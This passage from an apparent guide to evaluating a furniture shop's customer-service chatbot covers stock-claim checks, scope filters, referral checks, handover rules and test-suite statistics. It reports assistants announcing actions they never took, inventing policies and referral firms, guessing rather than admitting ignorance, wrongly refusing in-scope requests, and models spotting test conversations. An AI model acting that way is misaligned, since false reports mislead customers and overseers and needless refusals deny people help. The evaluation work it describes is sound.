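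Depending on the model, the checker found no support for 1.1 to 4.5 percent of number claims, 5 to 16 percent of action claims and 5 to 25 percent of attribute claims. These are averages over trials, so a conversation with two claims counts as much as one with twenty. The results for five of the eight models show that a model's rate of one kind of error is a poor guide to its rates of the others.

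| Model | Numbers | Actions | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4 31B | 1.1% | 7.6% | 5.6% |
| Gemma4 26B | 4.5% | 8.1% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 4.2% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.3% | 6.0% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3 30B | 2.9% | 15.8% | 25.2% |

Qwen3.6 27B had the lowest rates for actions and attributes but nearly the highest for numbers. A shop that tested only prices would have preferred Qwen3 30B, which announced actions it had not taken about three times as often as Qwen3.6 27B. Qwen3 30B also made the fewest tool calls, 15 per conversation, and often ran out of turns before filling the cart. An operator who saw only the call count might have mistaken this for efficiency.

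A test that checks only the final cart can miss false statements too. In one trial, GPT-OSS recommended liquorice twists as "slightly crunchy" when the catalogue described them as chewy. The customer chose another product and ended up with exactly the right cart, so such a test would have recorded a complete success.

The simulation was easier than a real shop in several ways. Prices and stock never changed, so stale records could not have caused errors. There were no delivery, returns or merchant policies to misstate. Most importantly, every product on the customers' lists was in stock, so the ordinary trials never tested whether an assistant would truthfully say no when a yes would please the customer, as in the teak-bench question. In ten trials per model, customers did ask for goods that the catalogue lacked, but those trials tested whether the assistants would refuse politically sensitive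 requests. The simulated customers were also unusually helpful and sometimes supplied an exact product name after a failed search.

A furniture shop with changing stock could therefore get more false claims about numbers than the study found, at least with the same models. Those models had 20 to 35 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and a larger one might do better.

### Guessing by leading models

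*ShoppingComp* (Tou, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models on finding real products on the open web that met requirements set by experts. GPT-5.2 scored 17.76 percent and Gemini 3 Pro 15.82 percent. The researchers had removed questions that most of the tested models could answer, and a model could lose points by missing a suitable product as well as by making one up. The scores are weak evidence of how often such a model would misreport a stock figure it had just looked up.

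More recent figures exist for a related weakness, guessing instead of admitting ignorance. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of factual recall with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The testing firm Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the "hallucination rate" is

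wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

The rate excludes correct answers. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 24 wrongly and declines 16 has a rate of 24/40, or 60 percent, although only 24 percent of all its responses are wrong.

Guessing rates vary widely between models. GPT-6.2 Astra guessed 59 percent of the time and GPT-6.2 Sol 55 percent, both at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort had the lowest rate, 4 percent. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, had the next lowest, 8 percent. Evidently, a model can have a low rate without wide knowledge if it readily declines to answer.

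This is relevant to the shop because the model cannot answer any question about stock when the lookup fails or never runs. But the benchmark asks about general facts, and a system prompt that tells the model to rely on lookups may change its behaviour. The rates are a reason to test a model for guessing before adopting it, but the shop's conditions are too different for them to predict the result.

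The shop can run its own version in an afternoon. It disconnects the stock lookup in a test copy of the assistant, asks about 50 products ten times each, and counts how many of the 500 replies state a stock level anyway. It then reconnects the lookup, asks about products it has never sold, such as a teak hammock stand, and counts any offer to deliver one as a failure.

### Remedies and their costs

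The most direct protection is to keep the model from writing the figures. The model chooses a sentence with gaps for the stock status and delivery date, and the shop's program fills them from the database. This prevents copying errors and invented digits. It doesn't help if the database is out of date or the model has selected the wrong bench, and the model may still write "so you'll have it for the weekend" next to a correct date three weeks away. The shop also has to write and maintain the sentences, which tend to sound stiff and suit a question about one bench better than a request to compare every bench under £200.

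Another option is to let the assistant discuss stock only after a successful lookup for that product. The program should enforce this rather than the prompt, because a model can ignore an instruction. Every question about stock then requires at least one call and a short wait. If 10,000 customers a month ask about stock and 1 percent of lookups fail, the assistant will tell 100 of them that it can't check at the moment, and some will leave. If the model guesses instead, some of those 100 will order products that don't exist.

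A third approach checks the finished reply before the customer sees it. Yang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *RealWorldShop*, built such checks into a shopping assistant and tested it with simulated customers and a catalogue of 3.28 million products from a large online marketplace. If the retrieved records do not support a product claim, one check rewrites it as a statement of uncertainty. Another blocks recommendations based on something the customer has since rejected or changed, and a third limits repeated searches. Separate components track the customer's wishes, choose the next action and retrieve product records.

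The full system reached a grounded purchase decision in 82 percent of sessions, according to a model judge, compared with 71 percent for GPT-5, the best of the other systems tested. The checks before sending were not the only source of that gain. The system ran on a version of Qwen3.5-27B that the researchers had trained further for shopping. Its success rate fell to 68 percent without the three checks, and to 61 percent without the component that tracks the customer's wishes. The framework also raised the success rate of the same base model, without any extra training, from 55 to 71 percent. Because the researchers removed the three checks together, these results don't show how much the rewriting of unsupported claims contributed. The success rate also doesn't measure how many sessions were free of false claims.

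Rewriting a claim to sound less certain has a drawback when a shop has good records. If the record shows zero, "the bench may be in stock" is safer than "the bench is in stock" but still a poor answer. The check should first trigger a new lookup, and the reply should express uncertainty only if that lookup fails. The check also delays the reply, because the software can't show the customer the text word by word as the model writes it.

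A check for false replies can stop more true replies than false ones. Suppose 2 percent of 10,000 replies about stock are false, and the check stops 90 percent of those but also 3 percent of the true ones. It will stop 180 false replies and 294 true ones. If a stopped reply only triggers another lookup, these false alarms matter little. If it sends the customer to an employee, the shop will pay people to confirm answers, most of which were already correct.

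### Invented policies

Assistants can invent policies as well as products. In 2025, users of Cursor, Anysphere's programming tool, found that it logged them out when they switched between devices. A support bot called Sam falsely told one of them that Cursor allowed only one device per subscription as a core security policy. According to CX Network's *Chatbot hallucination at Anysphere sparks customer backlash and subscription cancellations*, the correction came three hours later, after the story had spread and some users had cancelled.

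In a public reply quoted in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, co-founder Michael Truell said that the company had recently changed its session security and was investigating whether this had caused the logouts. If it had, the cause was a fault the company had not yet diagnosed, so no help page could have explained it. The bot invented a rule that fitted the symptoms. A claim check can catch such a rule only if it rejects any policy claim that has no written policy to support it. The furniture shop should require an approved page to support every statement about returns, guarantees or delivery charges, and have the assistant pass the question to staff when there is none.

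Air Canada's chatbot contradicted the airline's written policy on bereavement fares. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) quotes part of the chatbot's answer, which invited passengers who had already travelled to apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Comparing the answer with the linked page would have exposed the error.

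Air Canada argued that Jake Moffatt could have found the correct information on that page. The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. By the same reasoning, the furniture shop could hardly defend itself by pointing out that its product page had listed the bench as sold out all along.

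The Air Canada decision doesn't establish that a language model hallucinated, although people often cite the case as an example of this. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and the false sentence could have come from an old script. The tribunal didn't need to know, because the airline was liable either way.

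## Detecting out-of-scope answers and wrong referrals

An assistant can be right about stock, use the right tone and still send a customer to the wrong place. The furniture shop's assistant did this when it recommended Tarrow & Pell Assembly, a firm the shop didn't know. Checking answers against the stock record won't catch this mistake, so the shop also needs a written description of what the assistant should handle and a list of places it may send customers.

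### Four errors

The assistant may answer a question outside its scope. A customer who lets out a cottage might ask whether the bench is tax-deductible and get a confident paragraph about tax law. Zhou treats out-of-scope advice as a risk even when the advice is correct, because giving it can breach regulations or the operator's own policies. In Zhou's example, a user of clinical-research software asks its assistant about treatment. A fact check would not flag an answer that is correct but out of scope, so scope needs a separate test.

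The assistant may also refuse to answer a question it should answer. "Will the bench survive a winter outside?" is about product care, but an assistant told to decline gardening questions may refuse it. The shop seldom hears about this error because the customer can buy a bench elsewhere.

A referral can fail because its destination is invented, as Tarrow & Pell probably is, or out of date, like a phone number the shop stopped using last year. The destination may also be real and working but useless for the request, as when the assistant sends someone with a broken bench leg to the trade sales desk.

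The remaining error is handing customers over to staff too readily, so that employees spend the day answering questions about stock, or too late, so that a customer whose bench collapsed has to describe the accident three times before reaching a person.

### Where the remit ends

A question's topic doesn't determine whether the assistant should answer it. The assembly question is about the shop's own bench, so a topic filter will let it through, even though the right answer is no. "Which tools do I need to put it together?" is on the same topic, and the assistant should answer it in full. An instruction such as "help with our products and decline everything else" leaves both decisions to the model's judgment.

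It works better to write the boundary down as a set of borderline requests, each with the reply the shop wants.

| Request | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| "Can you assemble the bench?" | Say no and link to the assembly instructions |
| "Who could assemble it for me?" | Say that the shop doesn't recommend any firm |
| "Which tools do I need?" | Answer from the instructions |
| "Will teak oil stain my patio?" | Answer if the care page covers it, otherwise pass the question to staff |
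| "Can I bolt it to my balcony?" | Decline to advise and suggest asking the building's manager |
| "It collapsed and my mother hurt her wrist." | Apologise and hand over at once, with no opinion on whose fault it was |

Writing the examples makes the shop decide cases that a general rule leaves unclear. "You could try a local handyman" names nobody, so the shop may decide that it isn't a referral. If the shop doesn't settle this, one employee may mark the reply as a failure while another passes it.

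Two employees can separately sort 200 real requests into those the assistant should answer, decline, refer elsewhere or hand to staff. The requests they disagree on are good examples to include in the written rules. Staff can then use the full set as a test and count each way the assistant's choice differs from theirs. They should read the whole reply when they score it, because a search for refusal phrases would wrongly count "I can't give tax advice, but you can normally deduct garden furniture" as a refusal.

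Narrowing a chatbot's scope does not improve its answers within that scope. The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026) followed earlier reporting that found New York City's chatbot telling businesses to break the law. The city had limited the chatbot to questions about city government. Those questions include the rules the city sets for businesses, so the limit could not have removed wrong answers about those rules.

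### Why a model invents a destination

Providers train their models to be helpful, and in ordinary service conversations a helpful refusal usually comes with a suggestion. After the assistant writes "We don't assemble furniture ourselves, but", the most likely continuation is a referral to someone who does. If the input contains no such firm, the model can still invent a plausible name, just as it can invent a plausible stock level. A prompt that lists only what to refuse leaves the model to choose the referral.

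*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested what models do when someone asks them for something they have no way of knowing. In one case, the model was collecting a list of participants for a task, and a colleague asked which department had organised the meeting. DeepSeek-chat replied that it was Engineering, although nothing in its input indicated this. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked the person who had set the task. Among the models with complete results, the share of such cases in which they made something up ranged from 32 percent for GPT-4o to 50 percent for two smaller open models.

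All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the test used situations likely to provoke invention, so the rates don't apply directly to a shop's chatbot. The scores came from a model judge that agreed with people on about 76 percent of a sample. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models invent things because training on open-ended conversation encourages them to fill gaps. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the assembly referral well.

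The remedy is to give every refusal in the prompt a next step. Instead of "Don't offer assembly", the shop can write: "If a customer asks about assembly, say that we don't offer it and link to the instructions. Don't suggest a firm." When there is no useful next step, the prompt should say that the reply may end with the refusal. Otherwise the chatbot may follow an older instruction, such as the one about always offering an alternative.

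### The arithmetic of a scope filter

Many operators put a filter in front of the assistant, usually a small model that reads each message and stops those outside what the assistant is meant to handle. Even a filter with a very low error rate can wrongly refuse many requests, because nearly all customers ask about things the shop deals with.

Of the shop's 40,000 monthly conversations, say 5 percent, or 2,000, are out of scope. The filter catches 90 percent of these and wrongly stops 3 percent of the other 38,000. It therefore makes 1,800 right refusals and 1,140 wrong ones, so 39 percent of all its refusals are mistakes. Another 200 out-of-scope conversations get through. In general, the share of refusals that are wrong is

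f(1 − s) / (f(1 − s) + rs)

where s is the share of conversations that are out of scope, r is the share of those that the filter catches, and f is the share of legitimate conversations that it stops. The result depends heavily on s. If only 1 percent of conversations were out of scope, the same filter would be wrong in 77 percent of its refusals.

Making the filter stricter can do more harm than good. A version that caught 95 percent of out-of-scope conversations but stopped 6 percent of the rest would block 100 more out-of-scope conversations and 1,140 more in-scope ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful an out-of-scope answer could be. For a furniture shop, turning away a thousand buyers is much worse than occasionally answering a question about tax, while a pharmacy might accept many wrong refusals to avoid giving one piece of dangerous advice.

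The shop could reduce wrong refusals by having a second, more capable model review all 2,940 stopped messages. If that model released 90 percent of the legitimate ones and kept 95 percent of the others, 1,824 refusals would remain, and about 6 percent of them would be wrong. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a message that confuses one model is likely to confuse another.

To learn its filter's real rates, the shop has to read both conversations the filter refused and conversations it let through. Mistakes are easy to find among the refusals, since two in five contain one. Misses are much harder to find, because a random thousand of the conversations that got through would contain about five. The estimate of r is therefore rough unless the shop also writes its own out-of-scope messages and sends them through the filter.

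### OffTopicEval

A system prompt can also replace the filter, if the model follows it. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured how well models follow such prompts. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants with narrow jobs, such as scheduling medical appointments or answering questions about human resources. Each prompt set out the role, what the assistant should and should not handle, a fallback reply for everything else, and examples of good answers and refusals.

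A model wrote 50 in-scope questions for each assistant, and three people checked them. Every assistant got the same 3,351 plainly off-topic questions, which were multiple-choice questions on academic subjects from an existing exam-style test. The researchers tested 20 open-weight models in English, Chinese and Hindi, and six commercial models in English. These are some of the English results.

| Model | In-scope questions accepted | Off-topic questions refused |
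|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 99.5% | 25.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% |

Either column alone would mislead a buyer. Claude 3.5 Haiku accepted almost every legitimate question, but also nearly everything else. GPT-4o mini was stricter, but at its measured rates it would turn away about 13,400 of the shop's 38,000 legitimate conversations. Most of the models refused far fewer off-topic questions when Lei and colleagues disguised the questions to look relevant.

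A model's results could also change with its settings or the customer's language. Some Qwen models have a mode in which they write out their reasoning before they reply. With it on, Qwen-3 32B refused 38 percent of off-topic questions, down from 97 percent, while Qwen-3 30B refused almost 100 percent, up from 82. Gemma-3 27B refused 94 percent of off-topic questions in English and about half in Chinese. A shop therefore has to repeat its scope tests when it changes a reasoning setting or starts to serve customers in a second language.

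Lei and colleagues tried two remedies that need no training, both added after the customer's question. One tells the model to forget the text above, return to the system prompt and respond appropriately. With this reminder, Llama-3.3 70B refused 98.4 percent of off-topic questions, up from 69.7 percent, and its acceptance rate for legitimate questions barely changed. But Gemma-3 27B's acceptance rate for legitimate questions fell from 74 percent to 37, and Mistral 24B's, in Chinese, fell from 75 percent to 30. Perhaps some models followed the reminder literally and disregarded the question, which is part of the text above it.

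The other remedy asks the model to reduce the question to its shortest form and then answer it. With this remedy, Llama's refusal rate for off-topic questions rose to 96.5 percent, but its acceptance rate for legitimate ones fell by eight points. Gemma accepted 93 percent of legitimate questions, but its refusal rate for off-topic ones fell from 94 to 64 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's acceptance rate dropped from 97 to 57 percent under one of the two remedies, though the researchers label the remedies differently in their table and text. An operator who adds either remedy to a prompt needs to test legitimate questions as carefully as off-topic ones.

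The newest models in this study date from 2025, and current ones may well do better. A larger limit is that the test leaves out borderline questions. The annotators kept only in-scope questions on which all three agreed, and an exam question about physics is clearly out of scope for an appointment scheduler. The scores also measure only whether an assistant refused, not where it then sent the person, so an assistant could have a perfect score and still recommend Tarrow & Pell.

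### The Protein Data Bank's help desk

The Protein Data Bank is a public archive of more than 245,000 three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large biological molecules. Its branch at Rutgers University received about 19,000 messages in 2025 from scientists depositing structures. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (Chithari, Young and colleagues, 2026) describes the assistant that the branch built to answer routine questions from its own documents. The assistant handles scope at two levels.

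Before the assistant searches for documents, a separate call to a model sorts the message as on-topic or off-topic. Questions about depositing and checking structures, the archive's policies, file formats and laboratory methods go through, and so do greetings. The assistant declines sales pitches, job applications and spam. This check has only the easier task of recognising plainly irrelevant messages.

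When the documents don't answer an on-topic question, the system prompt instructs the model to say so and refer the user to the rating and comments box below the reply, where the support team can see the problem. The prompt also forbids email addresses and staff names in replies, so the model has one fixed place to send people and does not need to invent another.

At the furniture shop, the assembly question would pass the first level and reach the second, where the prompt can supply the approved answer. The first level would also need the earlier messages, because "and can you put it together?" is impossible to classify without them.

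Chithari and colleagues report only a preliminary internal evaluation, without error rates for the topic filter. They call the model fully deterministic at temperature 0, but Suzuki's results give reason to doubt this, so the filter might not always treat a borderline message the same way. It also isn't clear how staff could reply to someone who uses the comments box, because people use the help desk without logging in and the feedback record described in the paper holds the question, part of the answer and a star rating, but no contact details.

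### Checking each referral

The shop's list of approved destinations should contain every phone number, email address, web page and outside firm that the assistant may mention. Each entry should list the requests it covers, its opening hours and the employee who keeps it up to date. For example, the complaints line might take calls about damaged goods and late deliveries from nine to five on weekdays, but not questions about stock.

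A program can then find every number, address and link in a reply and check each against the list. It should first put them into a standard form, so that a number with a country code matches the same number without one. This program would miss the reply about Tarrow & Pell, which gave only a name. To catch it, the shop needs a model judge that identifies every person or organisation a reply refers the customer to. A program can then compare those names with the list.

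A destination that is on the list can still be wrong for the customer. The judge should therefore also name the kind of request, and the program should check that the destination is approved for that kind of request. Suppose that in 500 replies with a referral, four destinations are not on the list and 30 are on it but don't suit the request. A shop that checked only whether destinations were on the list would report an error rate of 0.8 percent instead of 6.8 percent.

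Entries also go out of date. During internal testing, Chithari and colleagues found outdated web addresses in the documents their assistant drew its answers from. An assistant can therefore repeat an approved source accurately and still send the user to a dead page. If the shop's list has 30 entries and each has a 1 percent chance of breaking in a given month, the chance that at least one breaks that month is about one in four.

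A program can test the links every night, and it should look for a phrase that belongs on the right page, such as "assembly instructions". Confirming that a page loads is not enough, because many websites respond to a dead address by showing their home page. Somebody also has to compare the page with what the assistant tells customers about it, since the link in Air Canada's chatbot worked but led to a page that contradicted the answer. An employee should ring each phone number from time to time, ask the question a customer would ask, and note whether the person who answers can deal with it.

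As with stock figures, the surest protection is to have the shop's program insert the numbers and links. The model only chooses a label such as "returns page", and any correction to the program's list applies immediately to all new replies. The model can still choose the wrong label or name a firm in the surrounding text, so replies still need the suitability check.

### Handing over to staff

The shop needs written rules for when the assistant hands a conversation to an employee. It should do so when the customer asks for a person, reports an injury, or repeats a question after an answer that didn't help. Staff can mark the message at which each of 100 test conversations should go to an employee, then count how many the assistant passes on earlier, later or never. They also need to check the log to confirm that each handover happened, because saying "I've passed this to our team" without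 opening a case is a phantom action.

Sending people to staff too readily takes up employees' time. If the scope filter passed the 1,140 conversations it wrongly stops each month to employees, at six minutes each, they would take 114 hours. That would still be better for customers than a refusal, and it would give the shop a steady supply of examples for correcting the filter.

Late handovers are harder to notice, partly because many companies measure success by containment, the share of conversations that never reach an employee. Brinsa (2026), in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, notes that a customer who gives up and closes the chat raises this figure just as a satisfied one does. If 34,000 of the shop's 40,000 conversations end without an employee, containment is 85 percent. If 4,000 of those customers come back within three days about the same problem, the assistant has settled at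 most 75 percent of conversations, and that figure still includes customers who gave up and never came back.

On October 20, 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed rules for automated customer service. A business would have to tell customers at the start that they are dealing with an automated system, and this covers phone menus as well as AI chatbots, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, reports that the systems would also have to give help in a "reasonable and timely manner" and not keep directing people to menus that don't answer their questions. Besides addressing missing staff, the proposal would count repeated irrelevant or incorrect replies against a business.

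Gold (2026), in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*, describes a duty to connect people quickly with an employee when the chatbot can't fulfil a request. In Brinsa's more detailed account, the duty is looser. The city would presume that a business offering no route to a person is breaking the rule, but the business could rebut this. The normal route would be a single step, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent", that puts the customer in a queue with an estimated wait. If nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the business could offer one of seven alternatives, such as a contact form, an email address or a promised callback.

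From January 1, 2027, a business in California must try to connect a customer with a person within 15 minutes or call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026), citing Ars Technica, describes the alternative as an appointment within one business day. An assistant that tells a Californian customer on Friday evening to "try again on Monday" could then put its operator in breach, even if the same reply had passed every test in December 2026.

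New York's proposal also includes record-keeping. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, from Chatbots Behaving Badly, says businesses would have to count conversations resolved without a transfer and conversations with customers who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. The second count would help identify some of the failures that containment figures miss. The logs would distinguish customers who reached a person from those who only joined a queue or received an alternative, but they would not show whether the person solved the problem. The furniture shop can record this by having employees mark whether each case was settled and by checking a sample of promised callbacks against the phone records.

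## What a fixed test suite can and cannot catch

A fixed test suite keeps known faults from returning. If a customer complains that the furniture shop's assistant recommended Tarrow & Pell Assembly, staff can add that message to the suite and fail any reply that names an unapproved firm. Zhou recommends building such a suite from the product's core tasks and past failures, and rerunning it whenever the model, prompt, retrieval system or documents change.

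A suite also lets staff compare two versions of the assistant on identical inputs.

### Fourteen new failures and six repairs

Suppose the assistant passes 460 of the shop's 500 tests, and 452 after an edit to the prompt.

| | Passes after the edit | Fails after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Passed before | 446 | 14 |
| Failed before | 6 | 34 |

The score has fallen by 1.6 percentage points, from 92 to 90.4 percent. As *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains, only the 20 tests whose result changed can show which version is better. If the edit made no overall difference, each of them would be equally likely to be a regression or a repair, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6, in either direction, is

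p = 2 × [C(20, 0) + C(20, 1) + … + C(20, 6)] / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.12

An exact sign test shows that an edit with no overall effect would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in nine, so the drop is weak evidence of a decline. A split of 15 to 5 would have given p ≈ 0.04, below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Comparing the versions question by question, or pairing, makes small changes easier to detect, because a question that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other. If the shop had tested each version on a different set of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.8 points instead of 0.9. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a programming test with 164 questions, on which two typical models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant without pairing, and by 8 with it. Also averaging over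 repeated runs lowers the requirement to between 2 and 4 points.

A p-value of 0.12 doesn't make the edit safe to release. It reflects only the total numbers of new failures and repairs, and the 14 new failures may have something in common. Staff should rerun them to remove false alarms, then read the rest. Suppose nine of the 14 are referral tests and none of the six repairs is. For referrals alone, p is 2/2⁹, or 0.004. If staff looked through six groups of tests before noticing this, they should multiply p by six, which gives 0.02, so chance is still an unlikely explanation. If one of the 14 replies sends an injured customer to an invented phone number, the shop should stop the release whatever the p-value.

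### Changes in what the assistant does

A test needs a pass condition, and staff can't write one for every request. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a statistic that needs no right answer. It sorts each response by type, such as answering, declining, passing the case to a person or authorising an action, and measures how often the type changes between two versions:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

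Here gₜ(x) is the type of outcome that version t chooses for request x. If 30 of the shop's 500 tests change type, D is 6 percent. Changes in opposite directions don't cancel. If the new version hands over 12 cases that the old one answered, and answers 12 that the old one handed over, the handover rate stays the same, but those 24 cases add 4.8 points to D. Abbas and colleagues point out that a change of type may be an improvement, so D only shows which requests to inspect.

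Some changes of type are random, so the shop should first calculate D between two runs of the old version. If that D is 4 percent, most of the 6 percent is probably ordinary variation.

A new version could get every stock question wrong while D stayed at zero, because "the bench is out of stock" and "the bench is in stock" both count as answers. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge this and advise using D together with a check of correctness. The shop could also define narrower types, such as "says the item is available", but someone would have to foresee which distinctions will matter.

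### No failures in 500 tests

Suppose the shop tests the assistant on 500 conversations drawn at random from its traffic and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is q, the probability of this result is (1 − q)⁵⁰⁰. This falls to 5 percent when q is about 0.6 percent, so at 95 percent confidence the result is compatible with any failure rate up to about 0.6 percent. At that rate, about 240 of the shop's 40,000 monthly conversations would go wrong.

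This limit is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of cases. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that drug regulators require this "rule of three" for side effects that no trial participant experienced, and warns that a drug may still cause a side effect that did not appear in a trial.

The table shows how easily rare faults escape.

| Share of conversations with the fault | Cases a month at the shop | Chance that 500 random tests miss it | Random tests needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
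|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400 | 0.7% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 40 | 61% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 4 | 95% | 30,000 |

These figures assume that the test suite detects every failure that occurs during a run. If a model judge detects only 70 percent of failures, the upper limit after a clean run of 500 tests rises from 240 failed conversations a month to about 340.

Hand-picked tests don't support even this limit. Staff write them from memory or take them from old complaints, so the suite may contain no question about, for example, bolting a bench to a balcony. In that case, passing every test doesn't show how the chatbot will answer customers who ask about it.

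Tests chosen for their difficulty can also be a poor guide to ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI compared two ways of predicting whether particular kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common after the release of a new model. One used prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and the other used a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The researchers cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the difficult prompts predicted the direction 54 percent of the time, which is close to chance, and the ordinary conversations predicted it 92 percent of the time.

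That comparison covered only prohibited content, such as sexual material. For GPT-5.4, predictions based on the random conversations were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model, partly because many rates had barely changed. The method was most useful when behaviour had changed substantially, which is when an operator most needs a warning.

The shop still needs hand-picked tests for rare, serious requests. If one conversation in 5,000 reports an injury, a random sample of 500 has only about a 10 percent chance of including at least one. The shop should keep the two kinds of test apart and use only the random ones to estimate how many customers a fault affects.

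Hand-written tests can also be easy for a model to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to pick out tests, it flagged at least 98.9 percent of the conversations from each group of traditional tests and 5.4 percent of real conversations. The main clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions. The shop can check its own tests by mixing them with real messages and asking a model to separate the two.

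### Running the same tests again

Running each test ten times produces 5,000 replies, but it doesn't turn 500 questions into 5,000. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates two sources of uncertainty in an average score:

variance of the average = (B + W/K) / n

The variance of the average score is (B + W/K)/n, where B is the variance in true success rates across questions, W is the average variance between answers to the same question, K is the number of runs per question and n is the number of questions. More runs reduce only the W/K term. In Miller's example, where success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, two runs per question reduce the variance by a third compared with a single run, and four runs halve it, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

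Repeating questions helps even less when a fault depends on the question. Suppose one customer question in 1,000 always triggers a false answer. A shop that tests 500 random questions has a 61 percent chance of missing the fault, even if it runs each one ten times. If it tests 5,000 different questions once each, that chance falls below 1 percent. If the fault were equally likely to occur on any question, ten runs of 500 questions would work as well as one run of 5,000. A shop looking for unknown faults should therefore spend most of its budget on new questions.

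The advice is different for comparing two versions. Wang measured both kinds of variation across many tests and model pairs, and found that random differences between answers to the same question usually added more uncertainty than the choice of questions. Repeated runs therefore make a comparison much more sensitive, but they don't show how the result would change with other questions, because every run uses the same set.

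Different wordings of one question also provide less information than the same number of separate questions. Miller found a similar problem in a reading test that asked several questions about each passage. After he allowed for this grouping, the standard error was about three times as large.

He also advises against lowering the temperature to make test scores steadier. Suppose the assistant's first word decides whether it answers correctly, and the right word has a 60 percent chance. If we ignore small differences between servers, the assistant would pass the test every time at temperature 0, while 40 percent of customers at the normal setting would get the wrong answer.

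*New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, calls the success rate on a particular set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and the rate on all similar questions "generalized accuracy". Two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second. If the shop reruns these 500 tests enough times, it can be almost certain that its edit made the assistant worse on them and still not know whether customers as a whole are worse off.

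### Conversations branch

Most of this arithmetic treats a test as a single question. In a longer conversation, each reply depends on what came before. Suppose that at each turn a customer can say ten substantially different things and the assistant can reply in three different ways. Five exchanges then have 30⁵ (24.3 million) possible histories. With one history per test, 500 tests cover about 0.002 percent of them.

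The number of possible conversation histories exaggerates the problem, because many of them almost never occur and others should lead to the same answer. The share of real conversations that the tests cover is more informative, but it falls exponentially as conversations get longer. If the suite includes the customer's message 80 percent of the time at each turn, it covers 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, of conversations with five customer messages.

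In a scripted conversation, the customer's next message may also not fit what a new version of the assistant has just said. For example, "The large one, please" fits if the assistant has asked which size the customer wants, but not if it has already listed both sizes. Staff can avoid the mismatch by supplying the earlier replies from a recorded conversation and testing only the next reply, but the test may then depend on a history that the new version would never have produced.

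Williams and colleagues used this shortcut for their ChatGPT predictions, and in early experiments they found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. It may work less well for a shop's chatbot, because an early mistake about the size of a bench can affect every later reply. Simulated customers avoid the mismatch because they write each message in response to the last reply.

The surrounding software adds more possibilities. A customer may be new or returning, a stock lookup may succeed or time out, and a session may be fresh or several hours old. Anthropic's tests missed the Claude Code bug that affected only sessions resumed after an hour.

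### Old tests and tuned prompts

A test that passes only if the assistant says the teak bench is out of stock becomes wrong when more benches are delivered. The shop can prevent this by running the tests against a frozen copy of its stock record, but then the suite won't cover products added later. If the shop replaces 2 percent of its catalogue each month, about 22 percent of the products on sale after a year will be missing from the tests.

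Customers' questions change too, so a suite written in June may contain nothing about delivery before Christmas. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next, although edits to the system prompt may explain part of this. Old questions are still useful, but predictions based on them are less accurate. When Williams and colleagues repeated their predictions with public conversations from 2023 and 2024, the predicted rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations.

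Abbas and colleagues recommend testing every update on both a permanent set of tests and a fresh set that reflects changes in the requests. The shop could keep its complaint tests permanently and draw a new random sample of requests each month. It should run the old and new versions of the chatbot on the same sample, since a lower score than last month's might only mean that the questions were harder.

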